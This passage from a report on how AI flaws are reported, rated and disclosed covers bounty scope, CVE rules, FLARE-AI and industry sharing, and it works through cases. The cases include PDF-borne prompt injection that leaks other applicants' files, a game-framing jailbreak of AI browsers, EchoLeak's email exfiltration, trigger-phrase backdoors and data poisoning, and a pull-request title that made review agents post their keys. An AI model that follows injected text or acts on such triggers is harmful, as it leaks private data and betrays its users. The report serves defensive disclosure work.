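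OpenAI excluded problems with its models' behaviour from its bug bounty and directed researchers to a separate, unpaid channel, arguing that such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Anthropic, by contrast, invited reports of safety concerns about Claude and extended its bounty to attacks on the model's safeguards, which it expected to improve with time and attention.

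But a bounty can be useful even if it doesn't lead to a permanent fix. A vendor can use a reported jailbreak to retrain the classifier that screens requests, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave noted that this can block similar jailbreaks too.

### Reproducing an attack that works some of the time

Suppose the LoanReader report passes the scope check. An analyst at the vendor opens the PDF, runs it once and gets a normal summary. If the attack really works 15% of the time, as 3 successes in 20 suggest, this will happen on 85% of first attempts. The chance of seeing no leak in *n* attempts is 0.85 multiplied by itself *n* times:

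- after 5 attempts, 44%;
- after 10 attempts, 20%;
- after 19 attempts, just under 5%.

Nineteen attempts would therefore be a reasonable minimum if the analyst could trust the 15% figure. But 3 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 3%. At that rate, an analyst who made 19 attempts would miss the problem more often than not, and would need about 100 for a 95% chance of seeing it.

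Checking a fix takes longer still. After changing its safeguards, the vendor needs about 300 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the attack now works less than 1% of the time. Even then, it has tested only this PDF, not a reworded version.

The analyst also has to recreate the researcher's conditions. The vendor may have updated the model since the report, or the researcher's trial account may have had different safeguards. The analyst can usually reduce the randomness in the model's answers to make the test easier to repeat, but may then never see an answer that customers get regularly. The most useful report would include the file, the product version, the time of each attempt and all 20 answers, including the 17 that didn't show the weakness.

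Repeating the result doesn't prove that the leak is real. Language models invent plausible details, so the income figures might belong to nobody. The researcher can't tell, because checking would mean looking at other applicants' files. The vendor can search its records for the figures, and if they match a real file, the report describes a serious breach. If they match nothing, the assistant has still put false figures into a loan summary, but many programmes would reject the report as a hallucination.

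### Rating severity

Analysts commonly score weaknesses in ordinary software from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They answer set questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much data the attack exposes. CVSS records whether an attack is simple or difficult, but it has no field for a success rate, such as 15%.

The omission matters because, as in the prompt injection tests on Fable 5.1, the risk grows with the number of attempts. One doctored PDF has a 15% chance of success, but an attacker who submits 20 under different names has a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. The rating should therefore account for how many attempts an attacker can make unnoticed.

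The severity of a weakness also depends on what the customer has connected to the model. One programme counted a manipulated output only if it changed a victim's account or data. Hidden text that manipulates the model would meet that test in an assistant that approves payments, but not in one that writes summaries for a loan officer. A vendor that sells a model to both kinds of customer can't give the weakness one rating that suits both.

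Four of the vendors that Piao and colleagues called active supporters had severity schemes specific to AI. Google's scheme assessed impact and probability separately, which suits a weakness like this one. The vendor could rate the impact as high, because other people's financial records are at risk, and the probability as moderate, then raise the probability when someone finds a more reliable version of the attack.

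### Payment and reply

Only 33 of the bounty programmes in the study published rewards that applied to AI weaknesses. Twenty of them used the same reward scale for AI weaknesses as for all others. Of the 13 with separate scales, nine paid more for an AI weakness than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI weakness than its highest reward for a conventional one.

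Policies varied more on response times. Among those that mentioned AI, 65% included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others. Some vendors set a limit, such as 90 days, while others promised only to answer as soon as possible. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that researchers complain most consistently about slow responses, disputes over severity and a lack of feedback.

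A vendor's reply also doesn't mean the flaw has been fixed. In November 2026, Matthews reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to let AI assistants work with other computer systems. The affected products included software from Amazon Web Services, and the researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. According to Alt Security, fixes were available for the five vulnerabilities it had identified publicly, but many of those it had reported privately were still awaiting fixes. This doesn't prove that publicity speeds up repairs, because the firm may have published those five only once fixes existed.

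### Legal risk and safe harbour

Testing someone else's system can be a crime even if the tester means well. In the United States, the main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Since May 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. But *Policy Pulse* notes that the policy doesn't bind courts, state prosecutors, or a company that sues.

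Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has no defence for researchers. The CyberUp Campaign, which wants to add one, proposes four tests: whether the benefit outweighed the harm, whether the researcher's actions were proportionate, what they intended and whether they were competent. The campaign lists the United States among countries that already protect researchers, but the Justice Department's policy guarantees them little.

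A person looking for jailbreaks is often allowed to use the AI product, so typing a clever prompt into their own account doesn't look much like breaking in. It may still violate the vendor's terms of use, and the vendor can close the account. Researchers who bypass technical locks also risk violating US copyright law. The government considers exceptions to this law every three years, and researchers hope to win one for work on the trustworthiness of AI in the round that opens in October 2027.

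Safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, whose proposal Piao and colleagues cite, asked AI companies to also protect good-faith researchers from losing their accounts. A safe-harbour clause appeared in 67% of the vendor policies that mentioned AI but in only 18% of those that didn't, though vendors with policies on AI also tended to have more complete policies in general.

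The clauses normally protect only testing within the programme's rules, so a vendor that puts jailbreaks out of scope may be withholding legal protection as well as payment. Many vendors also require researchers to obey "all applicable laws" without naming any, which does little to reassure a researcher who worries that the law is unclear. A vendor's promise also binds only that vendor, a limit that became important in October 2026.

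### The Cathedral dispute

*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic by Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. Cathedral used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems under the vendor's own disclosure programme. It says the agents found them in less than 12 hours, through weaknesses in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models.

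Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral, an AI startup, had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. The fullest account of Anthropic's response is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based largely on one in the Washington Post. According to Anthropic, Cathedral's researchers spent several days failing to break into its own software before they turned to products from outside suppliers. They reached some business contacts and basic account records, but no conversations with Claude, source code for its AI systems or model parameters. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

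Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules, failing to disclose everything it did inside the systems and exaggerating the consequences for national security. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice, and notified the software suppliers. It sees the findings as a warning to American companies that ordinary business software can expose their most sensitive technology.

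Cathedral and Anthropic both had reasons to present the episode in their own favor. Cathedral sells security tools to companies and government. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies have hired it. Anthropic was less than a month from selling shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, gave an outside opinion after reading Cathedral's draft at the Washington Post's invitation. He judged the problem significant and said that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though every company finds this difficult.

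That supports Cathedral's account of the weakness, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules. None of the three news reports identifies the rule Anthropic has in mind. The route through other companies' software is one obvious thing to dispute, because Anthropic can authorise tests of its own systems but not of a supplier's. A researcher who enters through a supplier's product could therefore lack safe harbour from the supplier even if Anthropic grants it.

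The amount of data retrieved also matters. A researcher can often prove that a weakness exists by retrieving one harmless record, and salary details and internal messages go well beyond that. But a report that stopped at the first record might not have shown how much was exposed. CyberUp's test of proportionality would depend on how many records the agents opened, which neither company has made public in these accounts.

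Incomplete disclosure, which Anthropic complained about, makes it harder for a vendor to tell a tester's activity from a real attack. If the tester leaves things out, the vendor may waste days investigating them or wrongly assume that a real intruder was part of the test. AI agents can take thousands of actions in a few hours, which makes a full account harder to write from memory but easier to produce if the software records each action. Programmes that allow agents could require that record with the report.

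### Reports written with AI

AI tools have also made it much easier to find and describe weaknesses. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who helps maintain open-source software, complained on a security mailing list of a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. He was describing the volume of reports and did not say that most were wrong. The difference matters to a vendor deciding how to respond, because a better filter only helps with bad reports.

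The reply in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) explains why good reports can overwhelm a project too. Language models have reduced the work of finding weaknesses far more than the work of fixing them. Suppose LoanReader's vendor gets 20 reports a month and spends two hours checking each, which is a week's work for one person. At 200 reports, checking takes two and a half people all month. If the same share of reports are valid, the engineers also have ten times as many weaknesses to fix.

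NIST faces the same pressure. It adds severity scores and other details to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it received nearly a third more entries in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Policy Pulse*. The newsletter gives no figure for how much of the increase comes from AI. In April, NIST stopped trying to process every entry. It now gives priority to weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit and to software that is critical or that the federal government uses, and has left about 29,000 older entries unscheduled. Companies that relied on NIST's scores now have to rate more weaknesses themselves.

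Piao and colleagues found that, as of August 2025, only two vendor programmes had rules on researchers' use of AI, such as a requirement to disclose it. Disclosure gives the analyst some context but doesn't reliably show whether a report is good, because Cathedral's agents found a real weakness and people have always written bad reports by hand. Three programmes asked researchers to suggest a fix. This used to show that the sender had understood the problem, but a language model can now write a plausible suggestion in seconds.

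False reports make especially heavy work for AI vendors, because an analyst needs those 19 attempts to reject a false claim that a PDF fools LoanReader 15% of the time. A vendor could shift some of that work to the sender by requiring the exact input and a small script that runs it repeatedly and counts the successes. The vendor's computers could then run the test overnight, and an analyst would need to read only the reports whose attacks worked.

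## How does a report reach the other vendors and users it concerns?

Suppose LoanReader's vendor confirms the leak and fixes it. The researcher then tries the same PDF on six other vendors' document assistants, and three also reveal text that seems to come from other people's files. The fix to LoanReader doesn't protect those products. Their vendors don't know about the problem, and neither do the banks and law firms that use them.

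An attack on one AI system will often work on another, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). In the summer of 2026, the security company LayerX disclosed a way to get AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to ignore their safeguards by making the model respond as if it were playing a game. LayerX says the companies have fixed the problem, according to *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026). But Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, says in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (Carnegie Mellon University) that many people who find a flaw never check other products, and that reports often go to a single vendor.

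### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems. Four belong to vendors (one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI). The others belong to coordinating bodies, public databases, the OECD and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency).

The shortest reporting form, for OpenAI's bug bounty, has seven fields, and the longest, from the US nonprofit MITRE, has 53. Anyone who reports one flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's bug bounty and CERT/CC must complete at least 30 required fields, many of them for the same information. The categories for flaws and harms also differ from form to form, so the answers are hard to reuse. Zhu and colleagues say that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

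Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Nine have a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations. The last figure counts stated policies, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors in practice, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. A vendor that did so would help a rival and admit to a flaw of its own.

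Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. Most of the organisations were North American or European. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while people who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. From the survey and these conversations, Longpre and colleagues identified five problems and designed their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, to address them.

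| Problem | Example from the survey | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels | A list of 15 reporting systems, with advice on when to use each |
| Scope is unclear | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its bounty covers three | Accepts any kind of flaw |
| Forms miss useful details | Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public | Six required fields, and up to 30 for people who can give more |
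| Reports stay where they arrive | Researchers fill in several overlapping forms for one flaw | Sends one report to several recipients |
| Little guidance on illegal material | Only one of the 12 systems has guidance on child sexual abuse images, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence | Asks about this at the start and directs the reporter to the authorities |

### Earlier proposals

FLARE-AI grew out of two earlier proposals. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues argued that disclosure should cover more than security, then helped test the idea that year at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Participants received a description of a model's purpose and of what was in scope. They had to support their reports with statistically valid evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes. The panel addresses a problem with ordinary programmes, in which the vendor decides whether its own product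 is at fault.

The second proposal came from a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI. Participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share findings. In the resulting paper, Longpre and other researchers also proposed that developers report on their efforts to fix flaws. Stanford HAI summarises the paper in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. FLARE-AI supplies the standard report and a way to send it, but it has no panel and can't make a vendor reply.

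### A report's path through FLARE-AI

In the first of the form's eight steps, the LoanReader researcher answers questions about past harm, possible misuse and child sexual abuse material. A report that involves such material does not proceed past this step. The answers about harm and misuse determine which later questions appear. The researcher knows of no harm so far, but an attacker could clearly use the PDF, so the form would probably classify the report as describing a vulnerability.

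The researcher then gives contact details, names the affected systems and describes the flaw. Optional questions cover how severe the flaw is, how to reproduce it, who it could harm and whether the researcher plans to publish. The form also shows the relevant vendors' usage policies to help the researcher identify which rule the behaviour breaks.

In the last step, FLARE-AI produces a report that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients based on the systems named in it. The researcher can remove any of these recipients, or download the report and send it independently. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally by default, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. This means the public can't use it to look up known problems.

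The form works less well for data poisoning. A researcher who finds the hacked accounting-template page can't name an affected system, which the form requires. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread through shared training data. For now, the researcher would do better to send the page's address, the dates and the hidden text to a coordinator, and ask it to contact every vendor that trains on web pages.

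Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had advised on the design, but that doesn't mean they accept reports through it. CERT/CC has connected the tool to VINCE, its system for handling vulnerabilities. CERT/CC staff and a specialist AI team at the same institute review the incoming reports and, if warranted, contact the affected vendors. They can also assign a CVE identifier and publish a notice.

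There is no public record of how many reports people have sent through FLARE-AI or whether any led to a fix. In early trials, security researchers used the form to report flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. The trials improved the form but couldn't show whether it speeds up repairs. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that such schemes also have to handle large numbers of minor reports and need the backing of credible organisations. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 could provide that backing by requiring NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and run a central database.

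### Coordinators and public databases

The researcher could also go directly to one of five organisations that accept reports about any vendor's AI. Longpre and colleagues examined most of their reporting forms in mid-2025, and the details below come from that survey.

| Organisation | What it collects | Fields (required) | Who sees the report | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any software, including AI | 23–29 (13) | Its staff, then affected vendors, then the public | Vendors, with CERT/CC's help |
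| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | 53 (15) | MITRE and organisations it shares with | Security teams that face similar attacks |
| AI Incident Database | AI incidents, mainly from news reports | 19 (7) | Anyone | Researchers and officials looking for patterns |
| AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database | Failures of security, ethics or performance | 13–19 (6) | Anyone | Developers who check the database |
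| 0DIN, run by Mozilla | AI vulnerabilities, for a bounty | 10 (9) | 0DIN and affected vendors, with a route to publication | The vendors |

CERT/CC is the best choice for the PDF attack, because it can contact all the affected vendors privately and agree on a publication date with them. 0DIN also puts researchers in touch with vendors and may pay them for their reports. The AI Incident Database and AVID have no process for passing reports to vendors, so a vendor might learn of the flaw at the same time as everyone else. They are more useful afterwards, because if several banks' assistants leak files over two years, a searchable record could show that hidden text in PDFs was the common cause.

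ATLAS asks for the most detail because its purpose is to understand how attackers work. A hospital's security team could use an entry on the PDF attack to learn what to look for in its own system, even if the hospital uses a different vendor. But none of these organisations can order a vendor to fix anything.

### Community reports on open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models get many reports in public. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing such models, gives each model a discussion page where users can describe problems and suggest changes. Software for running models usually has a public issue tracker, which lists reported faults and the replies to them.

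Public discussion makes a reported backdoor easier to confirm. Suppose a user of a downloadable legal model notices that it approves any contract containing a certain Latin phrase. If the user posts the phrase, anyone with the same file can test it right away, and the model won't change between tests, whereas a hosted one might. Someone familiar with the training data may also recognise the phrase. But a user has to find the phrase by chance first, which is unlikely if the attacker chose an obscure trigger.

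Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for malware. An older file format, pickle, can run commands as soon as someone loads the model. The scanners look for dangerous commands but can miss some. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on the site with malicious code that the scanner had not flagged. A newer format, safetensors, avoids the problem by storing only the model's parameters and a description of them. But neither a clean scan nor the safer format rules out poisoning, because a backdoor learned from poisoned data consists of ordinary parameters.

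A small developer who follows the steps in Sotiropoulos's guide after a report of poisoned data needs to take some care with each one. If the report concerns 60 training examples from one contributor, the maintainer should save copies before deleting them, since they are the best evidence of what the attacker wanted. The maintainer should then check everything else that person contributed, including under other names if the writing or timing matches.

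Deleting the examples cleans the dataset but doesn't fix models already trained on it. The maintainer has to trace and test those models, as a vendor would, and withdraw or clearly label any that respond to the trigger. An earlier model may not be a safe replacement, because the contributor could have been active for longer than anyone realised.

The warning then has to reach people who downloaded the model or built on it. Hugging Face lists the models whose makers have declared that they built on it, so the original model's maintainer can post a notice on each of those pages. Models whose makers didn't declare this won't be on the list, and a company that downloaded a copy a year ago may never look at the model's page again.

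A similar problem arose with LAION-5B, a dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that it included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION, the nonprofit that maintained the dataset, took it offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. People could use the new version to clean their old copies, but LAION couldn't make them do so, and cleaning the dataset didn't change models already trained on it. A maintainer would face the same difficulty with data that had been deliberately poisoned to alter a model's behaviour.

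### False reports, and true ones posted too soon

Anyone can post on a discussion page, including people who are mistaken or dishonest. A competitor could claim that a rival's dataset is poisoned, and potential users might avoid the dataset before anyone has checked. An attacker could falsely report that the newest version of a model has a backdoor, so that users return to an older version with a known weakness. An attacker could also report a real problem and attach a "cleaned" dataset that contains new poison. A maintainer can avoid this by deleting the bad examples from the original dataset instead of accepting the replacement.

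Tools that send one report to many vendors also multiply the work of checking a false one. If twelve vendors each ran the PDF attack 19 times to rule out a false claim, they would make 228 attempts in total. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse FLARE-AI's routing if it lacks proper access controls. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can reduce duplicate work by checking a report once before contacting vendors, though this takes time and CERT/CC has other cases to handle.

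Requiring reporters to identify themselves would discourage some false claims, but it would also discourage a contractor who has seen poisoned data at work and fears being fired. It makes more sense to judge reports by their evidence, because the maintainer can check most of it without knowing who sent it.

A true report can also do harm if it appears in public first. Zhu and colleagues blame the confusing channels for the number of jailbreaks that people post on social media instead of reporting. If the user posts the Latin phrase on the legal model's discussion page, a dishonest party to a contract can use it that day against any firm running the model. The firms are less likely to see the post because they have no reason to check the page daily.

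The user could instead post that the model has a security problem, leave out the phrase and ask for a private contact. GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, lets maintainers turn on private vulnerability reporting. But the maintainer can't privately warn thousands of unknown users, so the public notice telling them to stop using the model will also alert attackers.

### Exchange among the largest vendors

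The biggest AI companies have their own private channel through the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all the members at the time signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety and security information.

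The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists data poisoning as an example of a vulnerability. Sharing reports of poisoning could be valuable because the members' crawlers are likely to visit many of the same web pages. If one company found the hacked accounting page in its training data, it could send the others the address and the dates, and each could search its own logs.

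It is unclear whether this has ever happened. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. It doesn't mention any exchange about poisoning, or say how many items members shared, how quickly they shared them or what they fixed as a result. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or dangerous work.

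The members have reasons for secrecy. The information could help attackers, some of it is commercially sensitive, and rivals that exchange information must be careful not to break competition law. But the secrecy leaves outsiders to rely on the industry's own claims that the arrangement works, and a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member can't tell whether the others will hear of it.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may share information more readily when they are the victims. A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum*, relaying an April 2026 Bloomberg story, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese competitors that copy their models by training on the models' answers. All three lose money to copying, so each benefits directly from the others' help. A vendor that shares a jailbreak can expect to benefit only if the others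 do the same.

The Forum has also proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks, which rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Ferreira (2026) compares the scale to CVSS in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. With a shared scale, a company that receives a jailbreak from a rival could decide how urgently to respond before reproducing it.

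LoanReader's vendor is not a member, so it gets none of this information. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models, but it has not mentioned companies that build products on those models. The PDF attack might not qualify for sharing anyway, since the Forum focuses on threats to public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

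### Exchange with governments

AI companies also brief governments, mostly by choice. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes developers telling officials about a new model ability or early results from internal testing. These exchanges may be informal, and the two sides agree on what is worth sharing. The Forum wants clearer legal protection for companies that share this information.

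In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook on sharing AI security information for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the agency works with companies and other governments. It explains how to report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which protections apply and what CISA will do with a report. Reporting is voluntary, so the playbook's value depends on how many companies take part.

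Legal risk could discourage companies from sharing reports. A 2015 US law shields companies that share information about cyber threats from some lawsuits and other legal consequences. The law was close to expiring in November 2026, when a White House task force on AI discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. The Department of Homeland Security has also replaced a council in which officials and infrastructure companies discussed threats. The new council lacks the old one's liability protections (Health-ISAC, *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*).

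The US government also plans an information-sharing centre for AI, or AI-ISAC, which the White House called for in July 2025. Industries such as finance and healthcare already have ISACs, where companies exchange warnings about attacks. In February 2026, a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, described the plan as "a pre-decisional memo" and gave no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Andersen said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already do. The technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, had similarly argued for using the existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

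The government had not announced the launch of its planned AI-ISAC by early December 2026. A separate organisation using the same name advertised a launch webinar in October 2025, but it doesn't appear to be the federal centre. CISA's role has also become less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the agency has been absent from public discussions of the task force, and that experts think its absence could hamper its work with infrastructure companies.

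Another federal project, Gold Eagle, is already running. The White House (2026) launched it in July 2026 as a clearinghouse that uses AI to collect and rank software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the project doesn't order companies to fix anything, and that the administration hasn't said which agency runs it day to day or how it will protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle could plausibly handle a report that the document assistants leak files because their software fails to check who may open them. The announcement doesn't indicate that it would accept a report about a poisoned model.

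## Are customers told when a weakness is found or fixed?

After LoanReader's vendor fixes the PDF leak, the bank might read about it in an advisory, hear about it from a journalist or never find out. Vendors usually tell customers by publishing an advisory with a CVE identifier. They have a good deal of discretion over both, and weaknesses in hosted services and model behaviour often get neither.

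### How a weakness gets a CVE identifier

The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities to do most of the numbering. There are more than 530, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are vendors that number the weaknesses in their own products. Microsoft and OpenAI do this, and Anthropic was authorised to do so on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan on the site Forkast.

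The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 25 August, prevent a vendor from keeping a published weakness out of the catalogue just by declining to number it. The authority with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the weakness is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, that body must get another authority to number it, normally within a further 72 hours.

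The vendor has much more control over an unpublished weakness. The rules recommend disclosure when a weakness could cause significant harm, or when anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk, but they leave that judgement to the authority. An authority may not assign a number to a weakness that it expects to stay secret. Since the August revision, a vendor loses its right of first refusal if the only way to request a number is to accept terms that restrict publication.

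A CVE record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the weakness (if known), describe it in English and link to a public page about it, often the vendor's advisory. The rules recommend listing the fixed versions but don't require it. A vendor that is a numbering authority also needs a public place for its vulnerability notices that people can access without logging in or registering, though it can restrict access to extra detail. A notice only in the confidential part of a trust centre would not be enough.

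Customers mostly read these records through software. Suppose the bank has an AI coding assistant on 300 laptops, and a new record describes a flaw in versions before 3.4 that lets an attacker read private files. The bank's scanner compares the record with its inventory and finds 40 laptops still running version 3.2. If the vendor had described the flaw only in a blog post, the scanner would probably have found nothing.

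The matching often goes wrong. According to notes published by the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat told a forum in July that inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers leave customers unsure whether they are affected. Ray Carney of Tenable, which sells scanning tools, pointed out that a CVE record identifies a vulnerability but doesn't show whether to fix it first. To decide that, the bank also needs to know whether attackers are using the weakness and whether they could reach the laptops.

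### Hosted services

A hosted service has no installed version for the scanner to find, but the catalogue still accepts weaknesses in hosted services. Workshop notes from the CVE Program (2024) describe that year's new rules as technology-neutral, adding "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" Under the current rules, an authority may not decide whether to accept a weakness based solely on the type of technology. Records for products that exist only as hosted services are tagged as such.

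OpenAI (2025) takes a narrower view in its November 2025 policy, generally assigning CVE identifiers to weaknesses in software it distributes, such as a program that users install. It "will generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues." It also limits identifiers to exploitable weaknesses that it considers important, and lists the public ones on its trust portal. The policy seems to conflict with the ban on deciding by type of technology, though the word "generally" allows exceptions. For customers of a hosted OpenAI product, the lack of a CVE record therefore does not mean that nothing went wrong.

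### Model behaviour

OpenAI's policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with model outputs. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest argument for not assigning CVEs to models. It proposes two tests: whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users fix it. Most attacks fail both of these tests. Adversarial prompts can work against any model, so recording that they work against a particular one would give customers nothing to install or change.

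NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, where the database works as designed but the application is at fault for passing it unchecked commands. By that reasoning, the LoanReader leak could still get an identifier, because the application let text from one applicant's PDF reach another applicant's file. The CVE Program's AI working group reached a similar view in a draft playbook on when to assign identifiers to AI weaknesses. According to the CVE Board's October minutes (2025), the group found that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models.

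NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for data poisoning. A backdoor planted in a model is a specific, reproducible fault in a specific file, so a catalogue can track it. NVIDIA still thinks checking where data came from is often a better way to handle poisoning.

The CVE Program's rules are compatible with most of this. They advise against assigning a CVE identifier to a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique, which could well describe a jailbreak that gets past a vendor's classifier. They allow, but don't require, an identifier for a product that someone has modified to make it malicious. If the hacked accounting page had given LoanReader's model a backdoor, the vendor could probably have assigned an identifier, but could also have defended a decision not to. But under the rules, authorities that cannot reach a clear decision should err on the side of assigning one.

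Excluding bare models harms customers less than excluding hosted services, because an authority can still assign CVE numbers to many prompt injections as faults in an application. The weakness catalogue used in CVE records has had a separate class for prompt injection since 2024, according to an entry reproduced by CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's incident response centre. But authorities don't always use that class, and anyone who searches by it would miss EchoLeak, the best-known example.

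### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents to answer employees' questions. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions to Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions and send private data to the attacker. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* explains that in this kind of attack, the assistant usually hides the data in a link's web address and the victim clicks the link. EchoLeak did not require the user to take any specific action.

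The dates come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* and from the CVE record, as reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025):

- January 2025: Aim Labs, a security research team, reports the weakness to Microsoft.
- 9 April: Microsoft reserves the identifier CVE-2025-32711.
- May: Microsoft completes the fix.
- 11 June: Microsoft publishes the CVE record, and Aim Labs publishes its report.

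Customers therefore heard from the finder and Microsoft on the same day, about five months after the finder reported the weakness. Microsoft described it in one sentence, which said that command injection in Copilot let an unauthorised attacker "disclose information over a network". The record was tagged as covering a hosted service and gave no version number. Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the weakness and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

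The severity was also uncertain. Microsoft scored the weakness 9.3 out of 10, while NIST scored it 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database, which it runs. Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker might also alter some data, but NIST assumed neither.

With an earlier warning, a company could have stopped Copilot from reading outside email or kept its most sensitive files away from it. Customers could also have taken these precautions without knowing about EchoLeak. Willison notes that similar attacks had already worked on a dozen products, and explains that they are possible when a product can access private data, read an attacker's text and send data out. But customers needed Microsoft's help to find out when their own copy had been exposed.

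### Three coding agents

The next case involves software that customers partly control. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, lets projects run automated tasks when someone proposes a change to their code, and some projects use an AI agent to review the change. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, typed an instruction into the title of a proposed change. Anthropic's review agent then posted its own API key, which works like a password, in a comment. The same approach worked on agents from Google and GitHub.

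BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives the dates on which the researchers reported each weakness and what followed.
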